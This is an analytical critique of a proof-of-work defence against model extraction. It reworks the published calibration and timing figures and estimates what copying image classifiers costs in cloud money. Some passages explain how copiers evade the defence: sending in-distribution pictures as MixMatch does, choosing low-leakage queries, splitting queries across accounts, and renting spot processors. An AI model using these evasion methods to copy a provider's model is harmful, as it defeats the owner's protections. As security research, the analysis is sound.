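Ordinary PATE protects the training data by releasing only noisy answers and refusing further queries once the total privacy cost reaches a set budget. Papernot and colleagues also added a filter that withholds an answer when too few teachers agree. Under calibrated proof of work, the provider releases the original model's exact answer, sets no cap on the total privacy cost, and omits the filter because every query needs a privacy cost. The privacy cost therefore estimates what the answers would have revealed if the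 teachers had given them with noise, and does not limit what the user can learn about the training data.

The estimated privacy loss can itself reveal information about the private data, because it is calculated from votes that depend on that data. Papernot and colleagues add noise to the estimate before publishing it, which increases it by less than half. In calibrated proof of work, users can infer part of the privacy loss from the difficulty of their puzzles, and Dziedzic and colleagues don't describe a way to hide it.

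The teachers' votes can be sensitive. Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, trained 250 models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, using data that left out education. They guessed that a person had a doctorate whenever no more than 75% of the models agreed. On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without doctorates, 75% of the people they picked out had one. They also reconstructed vote counts by sending the same query to PATE many times and tallying the noisy answers, and PATE's own accounting assigned little privacy loss to these queries. A puzzle reveals the votes much less precisely, because its difficulty changes in whole bits and reflects a running total.

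### Simpler measures and the provider's costs

Training dozens or hundreds of extra models is a burden, so Dziedzic and colleagues also tested measures that need only the victim model:

- **Nearest neighbours.** The provider finds the training examples that look most similar to the query in the victim model's last layer. Their correct labels serve as the votes, and the rest of the calculation follows PATE. Zhu and colleagues proposed this version in 2020.
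- **Entropy.** If the model gives class *i* the probability *p*_i, the entropy is −Σ *p*_i log *p*_i. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely.
- **Gap.** This is the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest classes. A small gap means the model is unsure, so the charge rises as the gap narrows.
- **Out-of-distribution score.** A detector called Generalized ODIN estimates how unlike the training data a query is.

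The next table shows the ratio of the Knockoff attacker's total to the ordinary user's, calculated from the published results. A ratio of 1 would mean the measure does not distinguish the attacker from the user.

| Measure | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Entropy | 116 | 11 | 10 |
| Gap | 76 | 12 | 10 |

The comparison is imperfect because the CIFAR-10 figures come from 9,000 queries for PATE and 30,000 for the other measures. PATE still separates the two users least on every dataset, and its result on CIFAR-10 is especially weak. If the provider divides the 50,000 training pictures evenly among 50 teachers, each learns from only 1,000, and they will often disagree about ordinary pictures. The ordinary user already averaged 2.8 per query on this measure, against a maximum of about 3.6 under the simpler calculation.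 A customer whose pictures caused slightly more disagreement than usual could easily look like a Knockoff attacker.

The nearest-neighbour totals grow more like those from Rényi accounting. For random in-distribution queries to the digit classifier, the total rose from 1.01 after 1,000 queries to 4.04 after 8,000, a fourfold increase for eight times as many queries. Totals grow this way when the conversion to ε happens only once.

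Dziedzic and colleagues argue that privacy cost is more secure than entropy or the gap because calculating it requires the whole training set. Anyone who receives the model's probabilities can calculate the other two. The nearest-neighbour version has the same advantage as PATE, since its votes also come from the training data.

Entropy and the gap take the provider much less time to compute. Dziedzic and colleagues timed the service on batches of 64 pictures, with and without each calculation.

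| Dataset | Answers only | With privacy cost | With entropy | With gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.214 s | 0.464 s | 0.214 s | 0.214 s |
| SVHN | 0.250 s | 2.167 s | 0.250 s | 0.250 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.249 s | 1.031 s | 0.250 s | 0.249 s |

Measuring how much an answer gives away means the provider takes almost nine times as long to process a picture of a house number, an increase of about 30 milliseconds. That would be a minor delay for a customer, but a provider answering millions of queries would need far more hardware.

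### When privacy cost and usefulness differ

Dziedzic and colleagues define leakage as the amount of useful information a user gains from the answers, but they measure how much the answers reveal about the training data. Their blog post describes the puzzle's difficulty in those terms. The scheme assumes that answers which reveal more about training records are also more useful to someone copying the model.

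An answer's privacy loss can completely fail to measure how much the answer helps someone copy the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes a learning procedure that ignores its training data and sets all the model's parameters to zero. The model's answers reveal nothing about any training record, so their privacy loss is zero, yet a copier can recover the parameters exactly by solving a few equations. The paper suggests applying differential privacy to the parameters instead, so that answers would not distinguish between two slightly different models. It leaves open how to do this and how large a privacy budget it would need.

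A useless model is an extreme case. In practice, the substitute's quality and the privacy cost often rise together, because each additional answer tends to improve the substitute and adds to the privacy cost. Copiers without suitable pictures also have to send many unfamiliar ones, which tend to raise the privacy cost further because teachers are more likely to disagree about pictures unlike their training data.

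Results for active learning are mixed, though it should be another favourable case because the copier chooses pictures near the boundaries between classes. On ImageNet, these queries cost clearly more than random ones. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the costs of both kinds grew at similar rates. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, queries chosen for high entropy cost less than random ones.

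Papernot and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the assumption. PATE normally ends by training a student model on the teachers' answers, and Dziedzic and colleagues compare this student to the copier's substitute. PATE aims to make the student as accurate as possible with the least privacy loss. Papernot and colleagues found that these two aims support each other, because when the teachers agree, their answer causes little privacy loss and is more likely to be correct.

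"Scalable Private Learning with PATE" reports a student that reached 98.5% accuracy on MNIST from 286 answers, with a privacy loss of 1.97. An earlier version of PATE had needed 1,000 answers and a privacy loss of 8.03 to reach 98.1%. Part of the improvement came from a better choice of noise, not from the filter that selects which queries to answer. But the paper also reports that, for the same number of labels, students trained on the privately selected answers almost always did better than students trained on non-private ones. A copier can benefit in the same way. MixMatch, for instance, builds accurate substitutes with a low privacy loss.

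An answer scored as giving away a lot may still be of little use to a copier. Blurred, ambiguous or mislabelled pictures score high because the teacher models label them differently, but the victim model's answers to them are also more likely to be wrong. A copier who wants accuracy should avoid these pictures, though one who wants fidelity may still want to reproduce the victim's mistakes.

Papernot and colleagues also built a version of PATE that uses its privacy budget only on queries where the teachers agree and the student is not yet confident in their answer. A provider cannot see a copier's substitute model, so its measure cannot reflect what the copier already knows. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, extra queries improved results by up to 50% for a copier with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and by at most 1.4% for one with half of them, but the same query would have the same privacy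 loss for both.

When the copier had suitable pictures, substitutes trained on the victim's full probabilities, on its top choice alone, and on the true labels performed almost equally well. Each answer therefore saves this copier only the price of a human label, regardless of how the teachers would have voted. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* cites a commercial rate of about four cents per label.

The experiments of Dziedzic and colleagues contain similar mismatches. After 9,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier, the ordinary user and the Jacobian attacker had privacy costs within 2% of each other, yet the user's substitute reached 65.7% accuracy and the attacker's reached 30.5%. Two versions of Knockoff Nets had privacy costs within 6% of each other, but one's substitute was twice as accurate as the other's.

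The comparison used to reject query counts has the same problem. On the handwritten digits, the ordinary user and the Knockoff attacker obtained almost equally accurate substitute models from the same number of answers. If leakage means useful information, both users gained about the same amount, and the query count measured it correctly. Privacy cost also indicated that the attacker's pictures were unfamiliar. It mainly detects unusual queries, so it won't distinguish a copier whose pictures resemble the training data from an ordinary customer.

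## From measured leakage to puzzle difficulty

The provider has to convert a user's privacy cost into the number of zero bits the puzzle requires. Dziedzic and colleagues do this with two straight lines and an exponential function. Because of the exponential, small departures from normal leakage add almost no work for the user and large ones add a prohibitive amount, so the puzzle's difficulty depends heavily on what the provider treats as normal.

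### The calibration step by step

The provider fits both lines before it applies the charge.

The first line describes normal leakage. To fit it, the provider records how total privacy cost grows with the number of queries for a reference user, who resembles the ordinary user in the experiments. The provider can then extend the line to any number of queries. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the reference user's total privacy cost was 2,576 after 10,000 queries, so the line rises by about 0.26 per query.

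The second line converts time into difficulty. The provider times puzzles with different numbers of zero bits and fits a line to the logarithm of the times. Since each bit doubles the work, the line should come out close to

*k* = log₂ *t* + log₂ *r*

where *t* is the time in seconds and *r* the number of hashes the test machine tries per second. Dziedzic and colleagues combined eight runs in their timings. An average of eight such times has a standard error of about 35%, or nearly half a bit, so the provider should fit the line to many difficulties and not rely on any one of them.

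When a user sends a batch of queries, the provider then does the following:

1. It adds the batch's privacy cost to the user's total.
2. It uses the first line to find the total the reference user would have reached after the same number of queries.
3. It takes the absolute difference *x* between the two totals.
4. It sets the puzzle time to *a*^*x* seconds, with *a* = 1.0075.
5. It uses the second line to convert this time into zero bits and rounds to a whole number.

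Step 2 requires each user's stored total and the number of queries, which a provider that bills by the query already has. Because the first line is straight, the provider could instead store only the signed difference and update it after each batch.

The owner chooses *a* and the slowdown legitimate users should accept. Dziedzic and colleagues picked 1.0075 to slow attackers as much as possible while keeping legitimate users within their limit of twice the normal time. They offer the exponential only as an example, and in their slides they instead describe a linear model that maps privacy cost to time.

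### From a difference to a number of bits

The table applies the formula to a machine that tries one million hashes per second and rounds to the nearest whole bit.

| Difference *x* | Intended time | Exact bits | Whole bits | Mean time after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 s | 19.9 | 20 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 2.1 s | 21.0 | 21 | 2.1 s |
| 250 | 6.5 s | 22.6 | 23 | 8.4 s |
| 500 | 42 s | 25.3 | 25 | 34 s |
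| 1,000 | 1,760 s (29 minutes) | 30.7 | 31 | 2,150 s (36 minutes) |
| 1,500 | 20 hours | 36.1 | 36 | 19 hours |

The intended time doubles with every 93 units of difference. Because the difficulty is rounded to a whole number of bits, it rises in one-bit steps every 93 units, and the mean time can be from 0.71 to 1.41 times what the provider intended. For a customer already at the limit of twice the normal time, rounding could raise the total to 2.4 times the normal time. The provider can remove most of this error by issuing two puzzles. At a difference of 500, a 25-bit puzzle and a 23-bit puzzle together take 41.9 seconds on average, almost exactly the intended time.

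Even a user with no difference has to solve a one-second puzzle, because *a*^0 = 1 for any *a*. The undefended MNIST service took about 7 milliseconds per picture in the experiments, so a puzzle for every picture would have slowed the reference user more than a hundredfold. The reference user can therefore stay within the limit of twice the normal time only if one puzzle covers many queries. With a one-second puzzle, a batch needs at least 136 pictures on MNIST, 61 on CIFAR-10 and 29 on SVHN.

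### Charging users who reveal less

Because the provider takes the absolute difference, it also sets harder puzzles for users whose answers reveal less than normal. The Jacobian attack on MNIST ended with a privacy cost of 2,422, which was 154 below the reference user's, but its puzzles added 17.5 seconds, compared with 10.3 for the reference user.

An honest customer who sends easy pictures could face the same long puzzles. A unanimous vote on MNIST scores about 0.19, compared with the average of 0.26. If the teachers agreed on every digit a customer sent, the customer would be nearly 700 units below the line after 10,000 queries, and each puzzle would take two or three minutes. After 20,000 queries, each puzzle would take several hours.

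The provider could spare these customers by making puzzles harder only when leakage is above the line. But a copier could then send easy pictures first to offset the leakage from revealing ones later.

### The formula does not give the published times

At the end of the Knockoff Nets attack on MNIST, the difference is 5,301 − 2,576 = 2,725. For this difference, the formula gives a puzzle that takes about 7 × 10^8 seconds, or 22 years, to solve. Dziedzic and colleagues report 21,283 seconds, just under six hours, for the whole attack.

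Batching explains some of the published times. If each puzzle covers 1,000 queries, the reference user on MNIST spends ten seconds on ten one-second puzzles, close to the 10.3 seconds that the defence added. The MixMatch copier spends eight seconds on eight puzzles, close to the 8.2 seconds added. The next table applies the same assumption to other users and also assumes that their differences grew evenly from batch to batch. The last column is the published time with the defence minus the published time without it.

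| User | Final difference | Added time by the formula | Added time published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference user, MNIST | 0 | 10 s | 10.3 s |
| Reference user, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 9 s | 34 s |
| Jacobian, MNIST | 154 below | 20 s | 17.5 s |
| Jacobian, CIFAR-10 | 427 | 78 s | 52 s |
| Jacobian, SVHN | 845 | 2,400 s | 5,600 s |
| Knockoff Nets, MNIST | 2,725 | 8 × 10^8 s | 21,200 s |
| Knockoff Nets, SVHN | 7,738 | about 10^25 s | 32,600 s |
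| DataFree, MNIST | about 875,000 | more than 10^2,800 s | 262,500 s |

For small differences, the formula gives times of the right size. The largest relative gap between these times and the published ones is for the reference user on CIFAR-10. A typical departure of 180 units from the line, less than 1% of that user's final total, would account for it. For large differences, the formula fails. In the Knockoff attack on MNIST, it gives a time for the fifth of the ten puzzles that is longer than the whole published attack.

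An upper limit on puzzle time could explain the published times only if the limit or batch size varied between experiments, and the paper specifies neither. A limit of about 2,960 seconds, or 49 minutes, would reproduce the Knockoff result on MNIST and come within 2% of the result for 30,000 queries on CIFAR-10. But it would give about twice the published time for Knockoff on SVHN and more than twenty times the published time for DataFree on MNIST.

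The DataFree results are especially hard to reconcile with the rule. The defence added about 0.13 seconds per query on all three datasets, although the privacy cost per query was five times as high on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. On MNIST, DataFree had a higher privacy cost per query than Knockoff, yet its puzzles took about a sixteenth as long per query.

The published times also differ widely between versions of the scheme. For DataFree on CIFAR-10, the paper gives 2.95 million seconds (34 days) when PATE measures the leakage and 229 billion seconds (more than 7,000 years) when the nearest-neighbour method does. The slides give 4.59 billion seconds for a DataFree attack that takes 145,000 seconds undefended, nearly the same as the undefended time for the nearest-neighbour run on CIFAR-10. Part of the variation comes from *a*. Dziedzic and colleagues used a larger value with the nearest-neighbour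 method because its privacy costs are much lower, but they do not state that value.

The published formula therefore does not determine the published times. The missing rule may be in the experiment code, which is on GitHub according to the blog post by Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022).

Without a limit, the exponential shuts out any user whose difference passes about 1,500, whether copier or customer. With a limit of 49 minutes per 1,000 queries, a copier can always continue at a fixed price, which is about four cents per 1,000 answers if computation costs five cents an hour, as in the earlier examples. The value of *a* then affects only how soon a user reaches the maximum price.

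### Choosing *a*

Suppose that each batch contains *b* queries, that an answer normally takes *s* seconds, and that honest users stay within *x*_h of the line. The puzzle at most doubles their time if it takes no longer than the batch itself, so the largest value the provider can choose is

*a* = (*bs*)^(1/*x*_h)

With batches of 1,000 queries and *a* = 1.0075, this allows honest users to depart from the line by about 267 units on MNIST (10% of the reference user's final total), 475 on SVHN (6%) and 375 on CIFAR-10 (1.5%). The same value of *a* is much stricter on CIFAR-10 because an ordinary query there adds 2.8 units to the total, eleven times as many as on MNIST. Those units depend on the number of teachers and the noise setting, so a provider that changes either one has to choose *a* again.

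Small changes in *a* have large effects on the intended time. At a difference of 1,000, it is about two and a half minutes with *a* = 1.005, 29 minutes with 1.0075 and almost six hours with 1.01. With nearest neighbours, Knockoff ends only about 45 units above the reference user on MNIST. That difference would give a 1.4-second puzzle with *a* = 1.0075, and the provider would need an *a* of about 1.2 to make the puzzle last an hour.

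Other defences have more systematic ways to choose their settings. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a model's scores and fits a curve relating the amount of noise to its effect on the copier's training signal. When fitted separately for each model, the curve had an average error of 0.6% to 1.4% across more than thirty combinations of model and dataset. A provider using puzzles could report a comparable figure, such as the share of legitimate customers for whom the puzzles more than double the time taken.

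The second line holds only for the machine on which the provider timed the puzzles. In their slides, Dziedzic and colleagues list as an open problem how to set the difficulty independently of hardware, and they also ask how to hide the difficulty until the user has solved the puzzle. Otherwise, a user who knows the two lines and *a* can work out from each whole bit of difficulty how far the total is from normal, to within about 93 units.

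### Setting the reference line

The reference user in the experiments sends random pictures from a well-prepared test set. A provider with real customers would have to fit the line to their past traffic, which may already include queries from copiers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tests detection in whole user populations where colluding accounts make up as little as 0.5%. If each query from those accounts revealed twice as much as a query from anyone else, and all accounts sent the same number of queries, the colluding accounts would raise the average by only 0.5%. But copiers usually send far more queries than other users, so the provider would do better to weight all accounts equally than to weight all queries equally.

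The provider also needs to test the line on customers whose traffic it left out of the fit. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* fits its detectors on 80% of the benign traffic, sets a threshold based on the most unusual 5%, and fixes it before testing on attacks and the remaining benign traffic. A provider could choose *x*_h in the same way, accepting that about one honest customer in twenty would exceed it.

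A straight line may not even fit honest users. The nearest-neighbour total on MNIST, for example, grows more slowly than the number of queries. A line through its values at 1,000 and 8,000 queries reaches 44 at 100,000, but the total would be only about 22 if it followed the same curve. The provider would then give a large honest customer harder puzzles for revealing less than expected.

### When the customers change

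A user's difference builds up over the history of the account, while the allowance stays fixed, so a small but lasting departure from normal eventually leads to long puzzles. For example, a CIFAR-10 customer's photographs might be a little harder than usual, perhaps because they were taken on phones in poor light, and leak 5% more per query. After 1,000 queries, the difference is 140 and the puzzle takes about three seconds. After 5,000 queries the puzzle takes three minutes, and after 10,000 it takes nine and a half hours unless the provider caps it. The classifier needs only about 16 seconds for each batch of 1,000.

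Fitting a new line does not solve this problem if the old customers remain. Suppose half the traffic comes from the new group and the provider moves the line midway between the two groups. The new customers are then 2.5% above the line and the old ones 2.5% below it, and both are penalised because the difference is absolute. Each group reaches the nine-and-a-half-hour puzzle after 20,000 queries instead of 10,000.

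Dziedzic and colleagues suggest replacing the single line with upper and lower bounds when leakage differs substantially between legitimate users. If customers' leakage differs only by chance from one image to the next, the width of this band could grow with the square root of the number of queries. If some customers' images are consistently harder or easier, the width has to grow in proportion to the number of queries, which also lets an attacker extract more before the puzzles get harder. On CIFAR-10, the Knockoff attacker's total leakage was only 18% above the reference user's, and the adaptive version's only 11%, so a band wide enough for customers who differ from normal by 10% would impose almost no extra work on the adaptive attacker.

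The provider could instead let old queries gradually drop out of the total. Honest customers would then stop accumulating a penalty for small differences, but a copier could wait for the puzzles to get easier before sending more queries.

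## What the experiments found

Dziedzic and colleagues tested their defence on four image classifiers. The victim models for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they classified 99.4% and 92.2% of test images correctly. The victim models for SVHN and CIFAR-10 used ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, and had accuracies of 96.2% and 95.6%. The published tables give puzzle times for every dataset except Fashion-MNIST.

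The legitimate user was a program that sent random pictures from a dataset the victim model had not trained on and received labels in return. Dziedzic and colleagues also trained a substitute model on these labels, which shows how much an ordinary customer could have copied. The attackers' substitute models had architectures similar to the victim's, because shallower models can make worse copies.

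Each simulated copier finished its attack no matter how long the puzzles took. The experiments therefore measure how much time the defence adds, but they can't show whether a real copier would have given up.

### Time added to each attack

These are the main results for the version that measures leakage with PATE. The ratio is the time with puzzles divided by the time without them.

| Victim | User or attack | Queries | Privacy cost | Time before (s) | Time after (s) | Ratio | Accuracy of copy |
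|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reference user | 10,000 | 2,576 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 1.14 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | MixMatch | 8,000 | 2,047 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 1.14 | 99.5% |
| MNIST | Jacobian | 10,000 | 2,422 | 73.6 | 91.1 | 1.24 | 81.4% |
| MNIST | Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 5,301 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 289 | 98.7% |
| MNIST | DataFree | 2 million | 1.39 million | 14,375 | 276,904 | 19 | 95.2% |
| SVHN | Reference user | 24,000 | 7,918 | 833 | 859 | 1.03 | 95.6% |
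| SVHN | MixMatch | 8,000 | 2,629 | 278 | 286 | 1.03 | 97.2% |
| SVHN | Jacobian | 24,000 | 8,763 | 833 | 6,424 | 7.7 | 26.0% |
| SVHN | Knockoff Nets | 24,000 | 15,656 | 833 | 33,413 | 40 | 92.5% |
| SVHN | DataFree | 2 million | 1.52 million | 68,355 | 330,769 | 4.8 | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Reference user | 9,000 | 25,147 | 148 | 182 | 1.23 | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 22,378 | 132 | 163 | 1.24 | 91.7% |
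| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian | 9,000 | 25,574 | 148 | 200 | 1.35 | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 9,000 | 29,584 | 148 | 23,921 | 161 | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 98,355 | 494 | 86,185 | 174 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DataFree | 20 million | 71.4 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 9.2 | 87.2% |

CopyCat CNN sent the same kind of pictures as Knockoff Nets, so the two attacks had identical privacy costs and times, but CopyCat CNN's copies were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

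The abstract claims an overhead of up to 2x for regular users and up to 100x for attackers. The reference user's overhead is well within that limit, at 1.03x to 1.23x. Among attackers, Knockoff Nets slows down by more than 100x on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but DataFree slows down by only 5x to 19x. Elsewhere the paper claims a slowdown of more than 100x for most attackers, but only 8 of the 20 attack runs in the full table slow down that much, and all 8 are versions of Knockoff Nets or CopyCat CNN. The paper also claims that attackers' privacy cost grows up to seven times faster than a legitimate user's, but the largest per-query gap in these totals is 2.7 times, for DataFree on MNIST.

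The slowdown ratio also depends on how long a query took without the puzzles, which was 35 milliseconds for SVHN (house numbers) and 7 milliseconds for MNIST (handwritten digits). The puzzles slowed Knockoff Nets by 40x on SVHN and 289x on MNIST, but the time added per query was much closer, at 1.4 seconds and 2.1 seconds.

The "before" times probably include part of the defence, the calculation of the privacy cost. They are 7.4 milliseconds per picture on MNIST, 34.7 on SVHN and 16.5 on CIFAR-10. These nearly match the 7.3, 33.9 and 16.1 milliseconds that Dziedzic and colleagues measured separately for answering a picture and calculating the privacy cost. Answering alone took 3.3, 3.9 and 3.9 milliseconds. Compared with a service that only answers queries, the reference user's time would rise 2.5-fold on MNIST, 9-fold on SVHN and 5-fold on CIFAR-10, exceeding the 2x limit on all three. Most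 of that delay comes from the provider's calculation, so the provider could shorten it with faster hardware. The attackers' ratios would also rise, to between 356 and 683 for Knockoff Nets at the smaller query counts.

Other versions of the same defence produced very different ratios. When nearest neighbours were used to measure leakage, the ratio was 1.18x to 1.22x for the reference user, 579x to 1,347x for Knockoff Nets, and 74,000x to 1.6 million x for DataFree. Slides by Dziedzic and colleagues give 1.22x for users, 52.6x for Knockoff Nets and 32,000x for DataFree. *How to Keep a Model Stealing Adversary Busy?*, a blog post by Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022), gives 100x for CopyCat CNN. The provider largely determines the size of an attacker's ratio, because it sets the base *a* of the exponential. The experiments are more informative about which attackers a provider can slow down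 without slowing its customers.

### The copier the puzzles miss

MixMatch made the most accurate copy of every victim in the table, and the puzzles added little time to its runs. On CIFAR-10, its copy reached 91.7% accuracy with 8,000 queries, and the puzzles lengthened the run from 131.8 to 163 seconds. The reference user sent 1,000 more queries than MixMatch and got a copy with 65.7% accuracy. On MNIST and SVHN, the MixMatch copies scored slightly higher than the victims.

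An attacker who accepts slightly lower accuracy needs far fewer queries. In the nearest-neighbour experiments, 100 queries were enough to produce a digit classifier with 98.0% accuracy, and the puzzles added about 0.3 seconds. On SVHN, 1,000 queries gave 96.8% accuracy, again above the victim's score, and the puzzles added 1.8 seconds.

The defence misses MixMatch because the copier sends the same kind of randomly chosen pictures as the reference user. The two users' privacy costs per query differ by less than 1% on all three datasets. The provider never sees the extra pictures that give MixMatch its advantage, so any work it demands based on the queries falls equally on the copier and ordinary customers. Making the copier do a hundred times as much work would mean making ordinary customers do the same.

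*Beyond Labeling Oracles* argues more generally that if a copier can draw queries only from the same kind of data as the victim's, no defence can stop the copying without making the victim's model worse at its task.

MixMatch is also a counterexample to one claim that Dziedzic and colleagues make for their leakage measure, which is that no attacker gets a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy cost than a user with in-distribution data. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch's copy was 26 percentage points more accurate than the reference user's, and its privacy cost was 11% lower. On SVHN, its copy was also more accurate, at a third of the privacy cost. The claim holds for the other attacks only because their pictures or training methods are worse.

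Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge the MixMatch result and reply that a copier might not be able to collect unlabelled in-distribution pictures. Whether that is true depends on the task. For CIFAR-10, *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, which shares Nicolas Papernot as an author with the puzzle paper, treats collection as practically free, because anyone can search the internet for pictures of cats and lorries. It describes medical data as likely to cost more, both to collect and to label. The scarcity of hospital scans might therefore deter a MixMatch copier, but it would do so with or without a puzzle.

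A copier doesn't need all of the victim's training data. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, a copier sent the victim a random part of its CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained on the answers by ordinary means. The copy reached 79.2% accuracy with a tenth of the pictures and 92.1% with half of them, compared with 95.5% for the victim.

Dziedzic and colleagues say they took the queries for the MixMatch experiment, and an equal number of unlabelled pictures, from the CIFAR-10 test set. With 8,000 queries that makes 16,000 pictures, but the test set has only 10,000, so either the two groups overlapped or some pictures came from elsewhere. This casts some doubt on the exact figure of 91.7%, but not on the finding, which agrees with the earlier MixMatch results of Jagielski and colleagues.

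Some later work has dropped the assumption that attackers send unusual queries. *MISLEADER* (2025) trains a defence using altered versions of the provider's own training data, which stand in for the queries an attacker might send. The defence is meant to make the served model hard to learn from while keeping its predictions accurate for legitimate users.

### The price of a puzzle in money

Processor time is cheap to rent. Amazon Web Services' price list, *Amazon ECS Pricing*, gives $0.000011244 per second, or about four cents an hour, for one virtual processor in the eastern United States. The next table applies this price to the full time of each attack, including time the copier spends waiting for answers. It assumes that the rented processor solves puzzles as fast as the machine in the experiments.

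| Attack | Time, PATE version | Cost | Cost, nearest-neighbour version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch, CIFAR-10 | 163 seconds | $0.002 | $0.001 |
| Knockoff Nets, MNIST | 5.9 hours | $0.24 | $0.48 |
| Knockoff Nets, SVHN | 9.3 hours | $0.38 | $2.78 |
| Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-10, 30,000 queries | 24 hours | $0.97 | $3.27 |
| DataFree, MNIST | 3.2 days | $3.11 | $12,000 |
| DataFree, SVHN | 3.8 days | $3.72 | $20,000 |
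| DataFree, CIFAR-10 | 34 days | $33 | $2.6 million |

Copiers can pay less by renting spare cloud capacity. AWS sells it at up to 70% off, and Google Cloud advertises discounts of up to 91% on machines that Google may take back at any time (*Spot VMs pricing*). Such machines suit puzzle solving because the search is memoryless, so an interruption loses almost no progress. At 70% off, the CIFAR-10 DataFree run costs about $10.

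The 289x slowdown of Knockoff Nets on MNIST costs the attacker 24 cents because the original run took only 74 seconds. The slowed run takes about six hours, which might deter someone who has only a laptop and wants a copy within the hour. It also gives a provider that monitors its accounts more time to notice the attack. But with sixteen rented processors working on each puzzle, the run would take about 22 minutes and still cost about 24 cents.

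*Beyond Labeling Oracles* puts the cost of labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at $2,000 through Google's service or $2,400 through Amazon's. If the copier saves $2,400, DataFree's 20 million queries stop being worthwhile once each one costs more than $0.00012. The puzzles in the PATE version added about 0.13 seconds, or $0.0000015, per DataFree query. The provider would have to make them about 80 times as long, at more than ten seconds per query, to reach the break-even point. A copier who sends only 3,000 in-distribution pictures breaks even at $0.80 per query, which would pay for nearly 20 hours of computation.

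### How far the provider could raise the cost

The reference user's total time was below the 2x limit, so the provider could have made every puzzle longer. By the published times, it could have lengthened them all by a factor of 7 on MNIST, 32 on SVHN and 4 on CIFAR-10 before the reference user's total time doubled. DataFree's puzzles on CIFAR-10 would then have cost about $130, and those of every other attack in the table less than $95, still far below $2,400.

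The nearest-neighbour version charges unusual users more steeply, bringing the bill for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with DataFree to a prohibitive $2.6 million. In the same experiments, Knockoff Nets used real photographs to produce a slightly more accurate copy for $3.27, so a copier who can find such photographs has no reason to pay for DataFree. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on the charge for the cheapest attack that produces a good enough copy.

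For 30,000 Knockoff queries to cost an attacker $2,400, each query would have to cost eight cents, which takes about two hours of computation. The provider could give such puzzles only to users whose leakage is well above normal, but on CIFAR-10 PATE separates Knockoff attackers from customers so weakly that some customers might get two-hour puzzles too.

### How general the results are

All the victim models with published puzzle times classify small images into ten classes. Dziedzic and colleagues published no puzzle times for ImageNet, which has larger images and many more classes, and they tested no model that writes text. The leakage measure counts votes for a fixed set of classes, so a provider would have to adapt it for free-form answers.

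The test of the 2x limit is easy because the reference user also defines normal leakage. This user's leakage therefore stays close to normal almost by construction, and their puzzles are little harder than the minimum. The low ratios do not show what happens to a legitimate customer whose pictures differ from the reference user's.

Chance may also have affected the user's times. The main results give one time for each run, with no measure of spread. If a run of 10,000 queries involved ten puzzles, the number that best fits the published MNIST times, chance alone would typically change the added time by about a third in either direction, which is only a few seconds for the reference user.

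Fukuda's proof-of-work runs offer an independent comparison, since the victim was again a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The Knockoff attacker took 6.2 times as long as the honest user, and the CopyCat attacker took 7.8 times as long. In the experiments of Dziedzic and colleagues, both attackers took 131 times as long as the reference user, which is about 20 times the ratios Fukuda found.

Fukuda's electricity readings suggest one reason. The computer drew 180 watts on average during the honest user's run and about 110 during the attackers' runs. If both attacks began with the same 13 hours of work at 180 watts as the honest user's run, the rest of each attack averaged almost exactly 100 watts. That would fit if most of the honest user's 13 hours were spent on something other than puzzles, such as calculating privacy costs. Fukuda did not time an undefended service, so the readings can't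 confirm this.

It is also unclear how much the attackers' pictures differed from the honest user's. Fukuda says that both attackers and non-attackers chose pictures at random from data the victim had not trained on, but does not name the datasets. If the attackers' pictures resembled the training data more closely than those in the original experiments, their measured leakage would have been lower and their puzzles easier.

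## How attackers can lower the charge

An attacker can reduce the required work by sending queries that leak less information, or by splitting queries among several accounts so that each account's total stays near normal. Dziedzic and colleagues tested the first method in experiments. They answered the second with a short argument and a proposal they left for future work.

### Choosing cheaper queries

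Dziedzic and colleagues designed three attacks for copiers who know about the defence:

- **EntropyRev** sends the pictures with the lowest entropy, as the copier estimates it, in the hope that they will also have a low privacy cost. Active learning does the reverse.
- **WorstCase** knows the exact privacy cost of every picture and chooses the cheapest.
- **InOut** sends unrelated pictures with occasional runs of in-distribution ones.

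They argue that a copier who adapts has two conflicting aims, since the cheapest queries tend to teach the substitute least.

Their tests with in-distribution pictures provide little evidence about this, because every attack used up a fixed pool of pictures and so finished with the same total privacy cost. The attacks could change only the order of the queries. Partway through, EntropyRev had a lower privacy cost than random querying, but its substitute model was also less accurate in most cases. WorstCase gained little because in-distribution pictures differ little in privacy cost. A copier with more pictures than queries could leave out those with a high privacy cost, which these tests did not allow, but a copier with so many suitable pictures already faces only the normal charge.

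Attackers who send unrelated pictures have more to gain. The next table shows their results when the provider measures leakage with nearest neighbours. Knockoff Nets and CopyCat CNN share a row because they sent the same pictures and differed only in the accuracy of the copy.

| Victim | User or attack | Privacy cost | Time with puzzles (s) | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reference user | 4.58 | 88.9 | 98.4% |
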